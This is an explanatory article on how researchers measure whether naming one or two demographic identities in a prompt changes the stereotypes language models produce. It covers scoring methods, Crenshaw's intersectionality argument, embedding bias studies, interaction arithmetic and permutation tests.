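# Naming one or two demographic identities in a prompt: effects on the stereotypes language models produce

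## What does it mean to name one identity or two in a prompt?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in response to a prompt, meaning whatever words a user or developer gives them to work from. To find out whether that text carries stereotypes, researchers often hold a prompt fixed and change only the person it describes. Here is one request in four versions:

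- Write a short story about a person starting a new job.
- Write a short story about a woman starting a new job.
- Write a short story about a Black person starting a new job.
- Write a short story about a Black woman starting a new job.

The neutral prompt uses "a person" and names no demographic group. Prompts with "a woman" or "a Black person" name one identity each, and the stories they produce are the single-identity baselines. A prompt with "a Black woman" names two. Most audits of language models name only one identity. The effect of a second identity is harder to determine, partly because it could affect the text in several ways and partly because the answer depends on how one measures stereotypes in fiction.

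### From a prompt to a text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At temperature zero, it always takes the most likely token, so repeated runs produce the same or nearly the same text. At temperature one, it draws each token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt gives a different story on each run.

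Comparing one story about a Black woman with one story about a woman therefore provides almost no evidence, since two stories from the same prompt might differ just as much. Researchers usually address this by sampling repeatedly. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes a rerun of BOLD, an older test of open-ended writing about social groups. The rerun sampled ten responses per prompt at temperature one, while the original test took only one. Ten responses to the same prompt are not independent observations, because they share its wording, so the analysis groups them by prompt when estimating the margin of error. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) instead ran their models at temperature zero and had them rate 10,000 invented Indian personas on questionnaire items. They spread the personas over 50 everyday scenes so that no single scene's wording could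 determine the answers.

The kind of model also matters. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it completes "The Black woman worked as" the way similar passages in its training data continue. An instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use, is a base model that developers have trained further on requests paired with good answers and on ratings of its own answers. It treats "Write a short story about a Black woman" as a task to carry out. The extra training usually also discourages offensive output, so the model may refuse, add a disclaimer, or write something conspicuously flattering. A relentlessly inspiring heroine can come from stereotypes, as can a crude slur in a base model's continuation, but a test designed to catch slurs will probably miss the flattering stereotype.

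### Stereotypes and identity cues

*A Survey on Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines a stereotype as a recurrent, socially constructed association that assigns fixed characteristics to individuals because of the group they belong to. Stereotypes can sound positive. In *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*, Davani, Dev and colleagues (2025) give the example "women are polite", which reflects a history of expected servitude and could do harm in a system that recommends jobs. They break a stereotype into five parts: the target group, the attribute, the association between them, the people who hold the belief, and the context that gives it meaning. For instance, anti-Black stereotypes rooted in American history are not prevalent in the same way in South Asia.

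Applying this definition to generated text takes some care. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) points out that the usual definition, a fixed and overgeneralised belief about a group, leaves open how stereotyping shows up in language and how portrayals of individuals fit in, so researchers rely on intuition and their measuring instruments differ considerably. The four story prompts raise this problem. A single story in which a Black woman loses her temper at work doesn't generalise about anyone. But if she loses her temper in a third of five hundred stories, and "a person" in the same job almost never does, the pattern looks a lot like a stereotype, even though none of the stories states one.

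An identity cue is anything in a prompt that signals a person's demographic group. The simplest is an explicit label, such as "a Black woman". In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four types of cue in ordinary requests for advice, such as a question about unexplained weight loss. They told the model that the user was "a Black male", told it that the user's name was Tyrone, gave it an earlier conversation with a user from the group, or rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English ("I done had unexplained weight loss"). The answers varied more with the type of cue than with the group it signaled.

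Indirect cues can be ambiguous. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) gives the example of the name Sameer, which suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others, and uses characteristic habits instead ("Person A prays namaz"). Names also make it harder to compare one identity with two, because a name like Tyrone signals both race and gender, and there is no obvious way to remove one of them. The same is true of "Ms. Hernandez", which *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) gives as an example of the name-based alternative to writing "a Hispanic woman". Labels can name each identity separately, so Tonneau and colleagues could write labels for race only, for gender only and for both, as a single-identity baseline requires.

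Cues also differ in whom they describe. The person may be the user asking for advice, a character in a story, or a role assigned to the model. A stereotype about Black women might lead to poor advice in one setting and a caricature in another, so results from the three settings are not interchangeable.

### How researchers score the text

The simplest way to judge a few thousand stories is to count words and look for those that appear more often with one group than another. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) ranks words this way in the text that models learn from. Word counts are good at finding content nobody thought to look for. But as Davani and colleagues put it, not every over-represented association is a stereotype, and many of the words found this way are harmless, such as "her" in stories about women.

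Automatic classifiers give each text a score. VADER, a common sentiment tool described in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026), looks up each word's emotional value in a dictionary, adjusts for context by rule, and returns a number from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Sentiment scores can miss demeaning content because a text can demean someone in a cheerful or flat tone. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) gives the example "The man worked as a pimp", which sentiment tools often score as neutral. A regard classifier, which estimates how much social respect a text shows to the person in it, scores the sentence as negative. Regard is closer to what we want to measure here, but the standard regard classifier was trained only on formulaic sentences about gender and race, so its scores on a full-length story about a disabled Muslim man, for example, deserve little trust.

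Toxicity classifiers detect insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity. They do well on abuse that resembles their training examples but can do badly on other text. In a comparison in *BiasGuard* (2025), the ToxiGen classifier was right on 90.3% of the ToxiGen test set but 41.3% of a set of implicitly toxic texts. Any stereotypes in a chatbot's stories are mostly implicit, so a low toxicity score is weak evidence that the stories contain none.

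A growing share of studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores what another model wrote. Judges can follow a detailed instruction ("does this story rely on a stereotype about the character's group?"), and they agree with people reasonably well. For *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), two of its authors labelled 150 responses by hand, and they agreed with the judge almost as often as they agreed with each other. That check was small and done by people who designed the study, but *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) also found that human scores followed the judge's. The human scores covered a narrower range, however, so a judge may overstate the gap between mild and severe cases.

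Two other weaknesses bear more directly on identity. According to *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), judges with no instructions about whose viewpoint to take tend to align with White, college-educated annotators. And *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that typos and informal spelling push judges towards calling a text biased, to a degree that varies about tenfold between judges. If the label "Black" leads a model to write dialogue in informal spelling, a judge might mark those stories up for the spelling alone. (The experiments concerned noisy text in general, so this is a guess about dialogue.)

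Human raters remain the reference point for all of this, but they are slow and expensive, and their ratings are hard to reproduce. The stereotypes they notice also depend partly on who they are. A panel with no Black women may not recognise a stereotype that Black women know well.

### Crenshaw's argument

The idea that two identities together might matter in a way that neither does separately comes from law. Kimberlé Crenshaw's *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) introduced it through a handful of employment cases, the best known of which is a suit by five Black women against General Motors.

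The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit set out the facts in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970, the company's St. Louis plant employed one Black woman, as a janitor. Other women worked in the "cushion room", which made seats and upholstery, but no Black women worked there. The plant began hiring Black women for production in 1970, taking on 6 that year, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974, during a recession, it cut its workforce from 8,561 to 6,378 under the rule "last hired, first fired". The layoffs covered everyone hired after May 1968, including every Black woman in production. The plaintiffs argued that the seniority rule perpetuated the company's earlier exclusion of Black women.

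In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), a federal judge in the Eastern District of Missouri held that the Black women suing General Motors could bring a claim for "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". Their sex claim failed, partly because the company had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Crenshaw stresses that those women were white. The judge thought the race claim belonged with another race suit already pending against the company, but the plaintiffs objected that theirs was not purely a race claim. The appeals court did not fully accept the judge's reasoning. It upheld part of the outcome on other grounds and sent part of the case back.

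Separate tests for race and sex discrimination can both miss the exclusion of Black women. For example, a factory might employ white men, Black men and white women, but no Black women. It would pass both tests because it hires women and Black workers, and the exclusion would appear only to someone who asked about Black women specifically. In Crenshaw's reading, the court's approach protected Black women only as far as their experience coincided with that of white women or Black men.

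In her fuller account, Crenshaw writes that Black women sometimes experience discrimination much as white women do, sometimes much as Black men do, often as the combined effect of both, and sometimes as Black women, in a form that is not a sum of the two. Papers on language models usually quote her summary, that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", which can sound like a prediction that the pair will always come out worse than the two parts combined.

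In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, another case Crenshaw discusses, the court doubted that a Black woman could represent all female employees, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black female and not simply as a female. Crenshaw answers that a claim that doesn't mention race only looks more inclusive, because its racial content is unstated. The prompt "a woman" likewise doesn't specify race, and the model may fill in details that imply a white woman. If it does, changing the prompt to "a Black woman" replaces one implied race with another as well as adding a word.

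Still, Crenshaw was writing about courts, political movements and the lives of Black women, and a statistical test of model output captures only part of that. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness that draw on intersectionality and found that most reduced it to fairness metrics over demographic subgroups and included little about power or social context. Rahul and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own test, which looks for departures from what the separate identities predict. They call this "a working definition rather than the theory's own" and add that being flagged by the test does not show that a combination harms anyone. Crenshaw's list allows for both an additive model of intersectionality, where disadvantages accumulate, and an interactive one, where they combine into something more than their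 sum. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, draws this distinction and places most AI research nearer the additive model.

### What a second identity can do

For the story prompts, there are four possibilities besides the case in which the two separate effects just add up. The figures here are invented.

- Amplification: the character is angry in 10 of 100 stories about "a woman", 15 of 100 about "a Black person" and 40 of 100 about "a Black woman", so the stereotype is stronger for the pair than for either identity alone.
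- Dilution: the character is timid in 40 of 100 stories about "a woman" and in 15 of 100 about "a Black woman", so the stereotype is weaker for the pair than for "a woman" alone.
- Dominance: stories about "a Black woman" read almost exactly like stories about "a Black person", with different pronouns.
- Reshaping: stories about "a Black woman" keep returning to colleagues' remarks about her hair, a subject that hardly comes up for "a woman" or for "a Black person".

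Whether naming two identities amplifies or dilutes a stereotype depends on what the pair is compared with. A pair can have a stronger effect than either identity alone and still only match the sum of their separate effects, so "stronger" means little without a stated comparison.

Dilution also does not mean that a model treats the pair better. Crenshaw observes that American society does not see Black women as passive, whatever it teaches about women in general. A model that reproduced this view would write fewer timid Black women, and a test for timidity would show an improvement even if the stories contained a different stereotype that the test did not measure. The same stories can therefore show dilution on one measure and reshaping on another. Sentiment and toxicity scores are poorly suited to detecting this, since two sets of stories with entirely different content can have the same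 average score. Finding new content requires comparing the words and themes themselves, or having someone read the stories.

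## Do people, and the word statistics models learn from, hold stereotypes specific to combinations?

A language model can learn a stereotype about Black women specifically most directly from people who hold it and write it down. Psychologists have looked for such stereotypes by asking people to describe groups in their own words. Computer scientists have looked for traces of them in the statistics of large text collections, mostly using models that are now several generations old.

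### What people list for one identity and for two

Ghavami and Peplau (2013) asked American undergraduates to write down attributes of social groups. Some groups were defined by one identity (women, Black Americans, Middle Eastern Americans) and others by two (Black men, Middle Eastern women). Participants chose their own words instead of picking from a fixed list of traits, so they could name attributes that nobody had anticipated. The design resembles the four story prompts, with people in place of the model, but it has no neutral version.

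Participants gave attributes for the pairs that they did not give for either identity alone, according to W. W. Norton's *2.2 Sexism and Stereotypes*, a textbook account of the study. For example, they described Middle Eastern women as quiet, family oriented and housewives, but did not describe Middle Eastern people in general or Middle Eastern men this way. The textbook lists five attributes for each group, and only "loud" appears for both Black people and Black women. Participants described Black people as unrefined, criminals, athletic, loud and gangsters, and Black women as having an attitude, loud, having a big butt, overweight and confident.

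A later computer science paper, *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (Guo and Caliskan, 2020), used the study's attributes as test data. The chance rates it reports imply that 9 of the 14 attributes for Black women were listed for neither Black people nor women, and that the equivalent count for Mexican American women was 6 of 13. For these two groups, then, roughly half to two thirds of the attributes were specific to the combination.

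I'd be careful not to read too much into "new", though.

Free listing records what comes to mind first, so someone who didn't write "religious" for women in general might still have agreed with it if asked. Participants' answers for women without a stated race also most resembled those for white women, and their answers for an ethnic group without a stated gender were closer to those for the group's men than for its women. Twelve of the 15 most common attributes for Black men were also among the top 15 for Black people, compared with five for Black women. An attribute can look specific to Black women partly because participants thought of white women when asked about "women" and of Black men when asked about "Black people".

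The overlap also depends on the group. In the textbook's short lists, none of the attributes listed for Latina or Middle Eastern women are also listed for their ethnic group as a whole. For Asian American women, three of five are (intelligent, bad drivers, shy), the same number as for Asian American men.

### Doubly disadvantaged or overlooked?

An older view, often called double jeopardy, holds that disadvantages accumulate. A Black woman faces both racism and sexism, so she should fare worse than a Black man or a white woman. In 2008, Purdie-Vaughns and Eibach proposed a different account, called intersectional invisibility. They argued that people tend to picture the typical member of an ethnic group as a man, the typical woman as white, and the typical member of either group as heterosexual. On their account, someone with two subordinate identities doesn't fit the picture of either group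 well, so others overlook them as a member of both. Crenshaw's General Motors plaintiffs are an example from law, because their claim fitted neither the race category nor the sex category.

Being overlooked does harm, such as leaving people out of their group's history and politics, but it can also protect them from hostility aimed at the group's typical member. The two accounts therefore predict different outcomes in some cases. In a 2012 experiment by Livingston and colleagues, described by W. W. Norton, white women and Black men were penalized for leading in a dominant style, while white men and Black women were not. If the penalties for race and gender added up, Black women would have been penalized most. In a 2015 experiment by Andreoletti and colleagues, mostly white students rated people described by gender, race and age, and were less likely to see Black women in gender-stereotypic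 ways.

*Intersecting race and gender stereotypes* (2018) tested a related prediction with surveys in the United Kingdom and the United States. When its statistical model included stereotyping of both Black men and Black women, only stereotyping of Black men predicted prejudice. This fits the idea that attitudes to Black people are mostly attitudes to Black men, although the correlation can't show whether stereotyping causes prejudice or the reverse.

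For the story prompts, double jeopardy predicts amplification, meaning that "a Black woman" should draw more negative content than either identity alone. Invisibility predicts dilution, meaning that "a Black woman" should draw fewer of the usual stereotypes about Black people than "a Black person" does, and fewer of the usual stereotypes about women than "a woman" does. Neither account predicts much about what would replace those stereotypes, but the attribute lists provide evidence on this and suggest reshaping.

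### Word embeddings

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, usually several hundred. A program learns these numbers from the words that appear nearby in a large body of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers treat the lists as vectors and measure the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle grows. Static embeddings, such as GloVe, give each word one fixed list. Contextualized embeddings come from inside a language model, such as BERT or GPT-2, and change with the sentence, so "Black" gets different numbers in "a Black woman" and "a black car".

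To test for a stereotype, one can compare a name *w* with a set of pleasant words *A* and a set of unpleasant words *B*:

$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

A positive score means that the name is closer to the pleasant words. The effect size is the difference between the average scores of names typical of each of two groups, divided by the spread of all the scores. It can't exceed 2.

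Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, applied tests of this kind to seven models, including two sizes each of BERT and GPT-2. For Black men, white women and Black women, they compared each group's names with white men's names. Positive numbers below mean white men's names were closer to the pleasant words.

| Model and what the embedding represents | Black men | White women | Black women |
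| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT large, whole sentence | 1.05 | −0.05 | 1.68 |
| GPT-2 (117M), name alone | 1.43 | 1.06 | 1.64 |
| BERT base, name within a sentence | 0.85 | −0.59 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 (345M), whole sentence | 0.21 | −0.07 | −0.78 |

Wherever the gap for Black women was statistically significant, it was larger than the gaps for Black men and for white women, except in the BERT base case above. Tan and Celis conclude that the bias is worse for the combination than for either identity alone. This doesn't show that the bias for the combination exceeds the sum of the two separate biases. The measure couldn't show that reliably, because the sum can be higher than the maximum possible score. In the GPT-2 (117M) row, for example, the two separate gaps add up to 2.49, which is above that maximum. Tan and Celis describe their work on how the identities interact as preliminary.

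The results also varied widely between models. In BERT base, 71% of the intersectional tests showed a significant bias, but in the larger GPT-2 only 10% did. Race mattered more consistently than gender. Across the models and types of embedding, the comparison with Black men was significant nine times and the comparison with white women twice.

Lepori (2020), in *Unequal Representations*, measured how strongly embeddings represent Black women as women and as Black, which is closer to a test of invisibility. Both GloVe and BERT represented Black women as less feminine than white women and less Black than Black men. We would expect this if the models' training text treats Black women as untypical of women and of Black people. Lepori also points out that an embedding can represent a combination of identities differently without containing any particular stereotype about it.

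### Finding attributes that belong only to the combination

Guo and Caliskan went looking for such stereotypes directly. Their procedure works on GloVe embeddings and represents each group by common first names. To find the attributes specific to Black women, it goes through these steps:

1. Score every candidate word on how much closer it is to Black women's names than to those of Black men, white women and white men, each in turn.
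2. Keep any word that scores above a threshold in at least one of these comparisons.
3. Score the words that remain on gender alone (women against men) and on race alone (African Americans against European Americans).
4. Discard any word that scores above the threshold on either. Whatever is left is "emergent", meaning tied to the combination but to neither part.

Their example is "hair weaves", which people associate with Black women but not with Black people or women in general. Because of the subtraction in step 4, the procedure tests for reshaping.

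They tested it on 98 words, made up of Ghavami and Peplau's attributes and some unrelated words. It classified 84.7% of them correctly for Black women and 65.3% for Mexican American women, which they compared with chance rates of 9.2% and 6.1%. I think this comparison makes the method look better than it is. The chance rates are the share of words that are emergent, while the accuracy figures also count the words it correctly left out. A program that never flagged anything would score about 91% and 94%. The threshold favours catching emergent words over avoiding false alarms, so the low accuracy doesn't make the method useless, but these results are weak evidence that embeddings reproduce the attributes people list.

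Guo and Caliskan then measured the same kinds of association in four language models, using 10,000 samples of words in sentences from Reddit. They report that the largest biases they tested were about groups such as Black women and Mexican American women. The test design may explain part of this, because it contrasts these women with white men, who differ from them in both race and gender, and uses attributes chosen for their link to the women. Even so, the results differed between models. For the emergent attributes of Mexican American women, the effect size was 1.51 in ELMo, an early language model, and −0.32 in GPT-2, where the association was reversed.

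### Which combinations attract the most traits

Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, wanted a method simple enough to use on any text and any pair of groups. They took 100 trait adjectives, half positive and half negative, and measured how close each one was to words for men, women, Black people and white people. They subtracted each trait's score for women from its score for men to place it on a gender axis, and did the same for race. They then crossed the two axes to make four quadrants and counted the traits in each. For example, a trait closer to words for women than men, and closer to words for Black people than white people, counted as a trait of Black women.

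In a test on 143 occupations, the method assigned 59% to white men and 9% to Black women, compared with 48% and 5% in American employment data. It was much less reliable for individual occupations. It placed 57% of them in the right race-and-gender quadrant, and 69% of those with a clear demographic majority.

For traits, the result depends heavily on the embedding. The table gives the percentage of the 100 traits that fell to each group.

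| Embedding | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe, web text | 59 | 30 | 6 | 5 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia | 46 | 21 | 10 | 23 |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 40 | 24 | 15 | 21 |
| BERT, first piece of each group word | 26 | 61 | 7 | 6 |
| BERT, whole group words | 35 | 56 | 2 | 7 |
| BERT, whole group words, no sentence | 27 | 45 | 9 | 19 |

The headline figures come from the first row, where white men have by far the most traits and Black women the fewest. White people lead in every row, but white women come first in all three BERT versions, and Black women have more traits than Black men in four of the six rows. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that BERT, which processes the group words together in a sentence, may detect unexpected pairings such as a high-status woman. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

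They also looked at the kinds of traits associated with each group, after rescaling the scores to even out the numbers. In the web-text embedding, race and gender together made little difference to positivity. Positive traits made up 56% of those for white men, 50% for white women, 48% for Black women and 43% for Black men. Class made a much larger difference. Positive traits made up 78% of those for rich women but 18% for poor women, and 78% for rich white people but 21% for poor Black people. So a study that paired gender only with race could miss the pairings with the largest gaps.

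Because this method builds every combination from two separate measurements, it can't find emergent content, such as an attribute tied to Black women but to neither Black people nor women. Charlesworth and colleagues acknowledge that building combinations this way may be wrong for theories in which a combination has stereotypes that neither identity has alone.

### From embeddings to generated text

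If text generators reproduce the attributes people list, reshaping should be common for pairs such as "a Black woman" or "a Middle Eastern woman", whose attributes overlap little with those of the ethnic group. It should be harder to see for "a white woman", because people already seem to picture a white woman when they read "a woman". The embedding studies also give reason to expect race to have more influence than gender in pairs that combine the two, which would look like partial dominance. Their results are inconsistent on whether the pair comes out worse.

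An association in an embedding does not show that a model will write the stereotype into a story. The association summarises many uses of a word, including passages that criticise a stereotype as well as passages that repeat it. It is also relative, so "loud" can be closer to Black women's names than to white men's names without being a likely word in a story about either. The older models in these studies also had no instruction tuning, which can suppress some of what a chatbot learned from raw text.

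In *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?*, Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2024) combined 400 first names from 40 gender-and-ethnicity groups with 730 descriptors and measured the probability language models assigned to the resulting sentences. In Llama 3, "terrorist" and "extremist" were associated with Arab men's names and "refugee" with Arab women's. Similarly, Ghavami and Peplau's lists include "terrorists" for Middle Eastern men but not for Middle Eastern women. The same stereotypes appeared for the same groups when models wrote character profiles from names alone, although earlier work had found that sentence probabilities and generated text don't always match.

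This makes learned associations more likely to appear in the text a model writes, but sentence probabilities are already much closer to that text than distances between words are. Because the study uses names, it also lacks a single-identity baseline. Given the Japanese woman's name Kazuyo, Claude 3 Opus described a calm, shy, petite librarian who enjoys origami and tea ceremonies. The profile doesn't show which of those details came from "Japanese", which from "woman" and which only from the two together.

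## How can an effect of the combination be told from two separate effects added together?

Kazuyo's profile came from a single prompt, so we can't tell how much of it comes from each identity and how much from their combination. Separating these effects would require four versions of the prompt, naming neither identity, only the first, only the second, and both. The four story prompts about a person starting a new job follow this pattern, which statisticians call a two-by-two design.

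### Four prompts and one subtraction

Suppose a team generates a few hundred stories from each of those prompts and counts how many contain a particular stereotype. The percentages in this table are invented.

| | No race named | "Black" named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No gender named | 10 | 18 |
| "Woman" named | 16 | 22 |

Naming a woman adds 6 points to the neutral prompt's 10, and naming a Black person adds 8. If the two identities act independently, naming both should add 14. With $N$ for the neutral result, $A$ and $B$ for the single-identity baselines and $AB$ for the pair:

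$$\text{additive prediction} = A + B - N = 16 + 18 - 10 = 24$$

$$\text{interaction} = AB - (A + B - N) = 22 - 24 = -2$$

The stereotype is stronger for "a Black woman" than for either identity alone, which counts as amplification, but 2 points weaker than the additive prediction, which counts as dilution. The same 2-point gap appears in the table in the effect of adding "Black", which raises the figure by 8 points for "a person" but by only 6 for "a woman".

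Epidemiologists use the same formula to test whether two exposures together raise risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) apply it to lung cancer data in which the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The additive prediction is 1.51%, so the interaction is almost 3 percentage points. VanderWeele and Knol call a positive interaction "super-additive".

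The neutral result must be subtracted because $A$ and $B$ both contain it, and a plain sum would count it twice. Rennard and Xypolopoulos faced a similar problem in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026), which compares simulated survey respondents with real ones. They predicted a model's error for a pair of features by adding its errors for each feature. That sum is exact only if the model has no error for the population as a whole, so they also used a prediction corrected for the population-level error.

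The same arithmetic can detect both dominance and reshaping. If a model ignored "woman" whenever "Black" was present, the pair in the table would score 18 and the interaction would be −6, cancelling the effect of "woman". A negative interaction can therefore mean that the model is ignoring one identity. Reshaping produces a large positive interaction on a theme that neither identity affects much on its own. If remarks about hair appeared in 0% of neutral stories, 1% for "a woman", 2% for "a Black person" and 30% for "a Black woman", the interaction would be 27 points.

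Small interactions are hard to detect because random error in each of the four figures adds to the error in the result. With 500 stories per prompt, the interaction in the table has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the −2 could easily be due to chance. The team would need roughly 5,200 stories per prompt for an interaction of that size to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Even with an interaction of zero, the pair can get unfair treatment. With a score of exactly 24, "a Black woman" would still draw the stereotype more often than anyone else in the table. *Understanding unequal ageing*, a review of research on intersectionality and health, notes that some scholars have wrongly treated the lack of an interaction as disproving intersectionality, although additive effects alone can leave large gaps between groups.

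The choice of reference matters too. The reference group in the cancer data does not smoke, but a character introduced as "a person" still has a race and a gender, which the model may fill in. A study could instead name both identities every time (white man, white woman, Black man, Black woman), but it would be measuring something slightly different. Other studies have no neutral prompt and use the average over all the prompts they tested. In the table above, that average is 16.5, the average for the two "woman" prompts is 19 and the average for the two "Black" prompts is 20. Adding both differences to the overall average predicts 22.5 for the pair, which makes the interaction −0.5. That is a quarter of the four-prompt figure from the same data, so interaction sizes from studies that use different references are not comparable.

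### Several traits at once

A story or a profile has more than one trait. Rahul and colleagues give an example in which a model rates a woman 3 points higher on anxiety than a Hindu man and rates a Muslim 4 points higher on depression. If the two identities don't interact, the model rates a Muslim woman 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression. By the Pythagorean theorem, her distance from the Hindu man is 5 points, which is greater than the distance either identity produces alone.

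Audits commonly count a combination as intersectional if it lies farther from the reference than each of its parts does. Rahul and colleagues call this criterion the single-attribute baseline and cite Tan and Celis's embedding tests as an example. The Muslim woman in the example meets the criterion by 1 point (5 against 4), even though adding the separate effects together predicts her ratings exactly.

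The criterion is also more sensitive to some real interactions than to others. Suppose the pair departs from its prediction by 1.5 points. The distance grows from 5 to 6.5 if the departure is in the same direction as the combined shift, but only to about 5.2 if it is at a right angle to that shift.

Rahul and colleagues prove exactly when addition alone satisfies the criterion. Let $u$ and $v$ be the shifts that the two identities cause, each a list with one number per trait. Write $\|u\|$ for the length of $u$, and $\langle u, v \rangle$ for the sum of the trait-by-trait products, which is positive when the shifts point in broadly similar directions and zero when they are at right angles. With no interaction, the pair lies farther from the reference than both of its parts if and only if

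$$\langle u, v \rangle > -\tfrac{1}{2}\min(\|u\|^2, \|v\|^2).$$

The proof is short. Let $u$ be the longer shift, or either one if they are equal. With no interaction the pair's shift is $u + v$, so the criterion holds exactly when $\|u+v\| > \|u\|$. Lengths are never negative, so squaring both sides keeps the inequality, and

$$\|u+v\|^2 - \|u\|^2 = \|v\|^2 + 2\langle u, v \rangle.$$

The right-hand side is positive exactly when $\langle u, v \rangle > -\tfrac{1}{2}\|v\|^2$, and $\|v\|^2$ is the smaller of the two squared lengths. This completes the proof.

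If both shifts have the same length $r$ and the angle between them is $\theta$, then $\langle u, v \rangle = r^2\cos\theta$, and the condition becomes $\cos\theta > -\tfrac{1}{2}$, or an angle below 120 degrees. At exactly 120 degrees, the two shifts and their sum form an equilateral triangle, so the pair is as far from the reference as each part. For unequal shifts, the limit is closer to a right angle, about 97 degrees when one shift is four times as long as the other.

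So on a single score, the criterion is met even without an interaction, unless the two identities push the score in clearly opposite directions. When they do, the criterion can miss a real interaction. In an invented example, the neutral prompt scores 10, the two identities score 16 and 5 on their own, and the pair scores 15. Adding the separate effects of +6 and −5 to the neutral score predicts 11, so there is an interaction of +4. The criterion misses it because the pair scores below the 16 of one identity alone.

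### Two ways of simulating chance

Audits usually add a significance test to check that a pair's extra distance isn't random variation. A common kind of test alters the data many times to remove the effect being tested, recomputes the result each time, and checks whether the real result stands out from the recomputed ones, which statisticians call a null distribution. For the test to be reliable, the alteration should remove the interaction and nothing else.

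The version that Rahul and colleagues call the shuffle null works like this:

1. Leave every persona's ratings in place, but give each persona the identity labels of another one, chosen at random.
2. Recompute the average ratings for every group, and how far each pair exceeds its parts.
3. Repeat many times, and flag a pair if its real excess is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

After shuffling, "woman" is no longer associated with anxiety, and "Muslim" no longer with depression. The shifts of 3 and 4 points and the excess all shrink to almost nothing. The excess of 1 point in the original data is therefore much larger than the shuffled values. The test indicates an interaction in data that has none, because it has detected only that identity has some effect.

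*Permutation tests for experimental data* calls reordering the outcomes "generally indefensible" when variables other than the one being tested also affect those outcomes. In a test for an effect of the combination, those other variables are the two identities, each with its own separate effect.

Rahul and colleagues' own method, ADDIS (for Additive Intersectional Screen), uses a different null. It starts from the additive prediction. Their personas each have a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste, and a regression gives each value of each attribute its own effect on the ratings, with no terms for combinations. It includes all six attributes because a group of, say, Muslim women might happen to contain more poor personas than usual, and a model with only religion and gender would mistake the effect of poverty for an interaction. The screen then proceeds as follows:

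1. Split each persona's ratings into the part that the regression predicts and the residual, which is everything left over.
2. Average the residuals of all personas in a pair, such as Muslim women. The length of this average is the pair's distance from its additive prediction.
3. Build an altered dataset by keeping every predicted part, flipping the sign of each persona's residual at random, and adding the two back together.
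4. Refit the regression to the altered data and measure the distances again. Do this 2,000 times.
5. Put all pairs on a common scale, since small groups vary more by chance, and record the largest value in each altered dataset. Flag a real pair only if it exceeds 95% of these maxima.

The flips in step 3 don't change the effects of "woman" and "Muslim", because those are in the predicted part. A real interaction is in the residuals, where it shifts the values for all Muslim women in the same direction. The flips reverse about half of these shifts, so the shifts cancel out.

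The screen covers 738 pairs, so testing each one separately at the 5% level would flag about 37 by chance. Step 5 instead compares each pair with the largest result that chance produces across all pairs, which is meant to hold the probability of even one false flag to 5%.

The method is approximate because an exact test would need the true separate effects. Researchers only have estimates, and estimating the effects makes the residuals slightly dependent on each other, as Winkler and colleagues explain in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*. Rahul and colleagues, who follow that paper, therefore checked the error rate on simulated data. Across 22 settings, the share of datasets with a false flag ranged from 2.6% to 7.0%, which is close enough to 5% for most purposes.

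### A test on data with a known answer

No one knows which interactions are present in a model's real answers, so Rahul and colleagues built datasets with known interactions. They took real ratings from three language models and reconstructed each persona's ratings as the overall average, plus the separate shift for each of its six attribute values, plus the remainder those didn't explain, with its sign randomized. These datasets keep the real separate effects but contain no interactions, so any interaction a method reports is a false positive. To measure how many interactions a method finds, they added some of known size by shifting the ratings of all personas that had both attribute values in a few chosen pairs.

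They made 150 datasets without interactions, each with the same 738 subgroups, and ran both criteria on them. For the last two columns, they planted interactions equal in size to one standard deviation of the residuals.

| Criterion | Null | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found | Flags that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair exceeds both parts | Shuffled labels | 66.1 | 47.9% | 6% |
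| Pair exceeds both parts | Flipped residuals | 0.03 | 32.4% | 99% |
| Distance from additive prediction | Flipped residuals | 0.09 | 84.4% | 99% |

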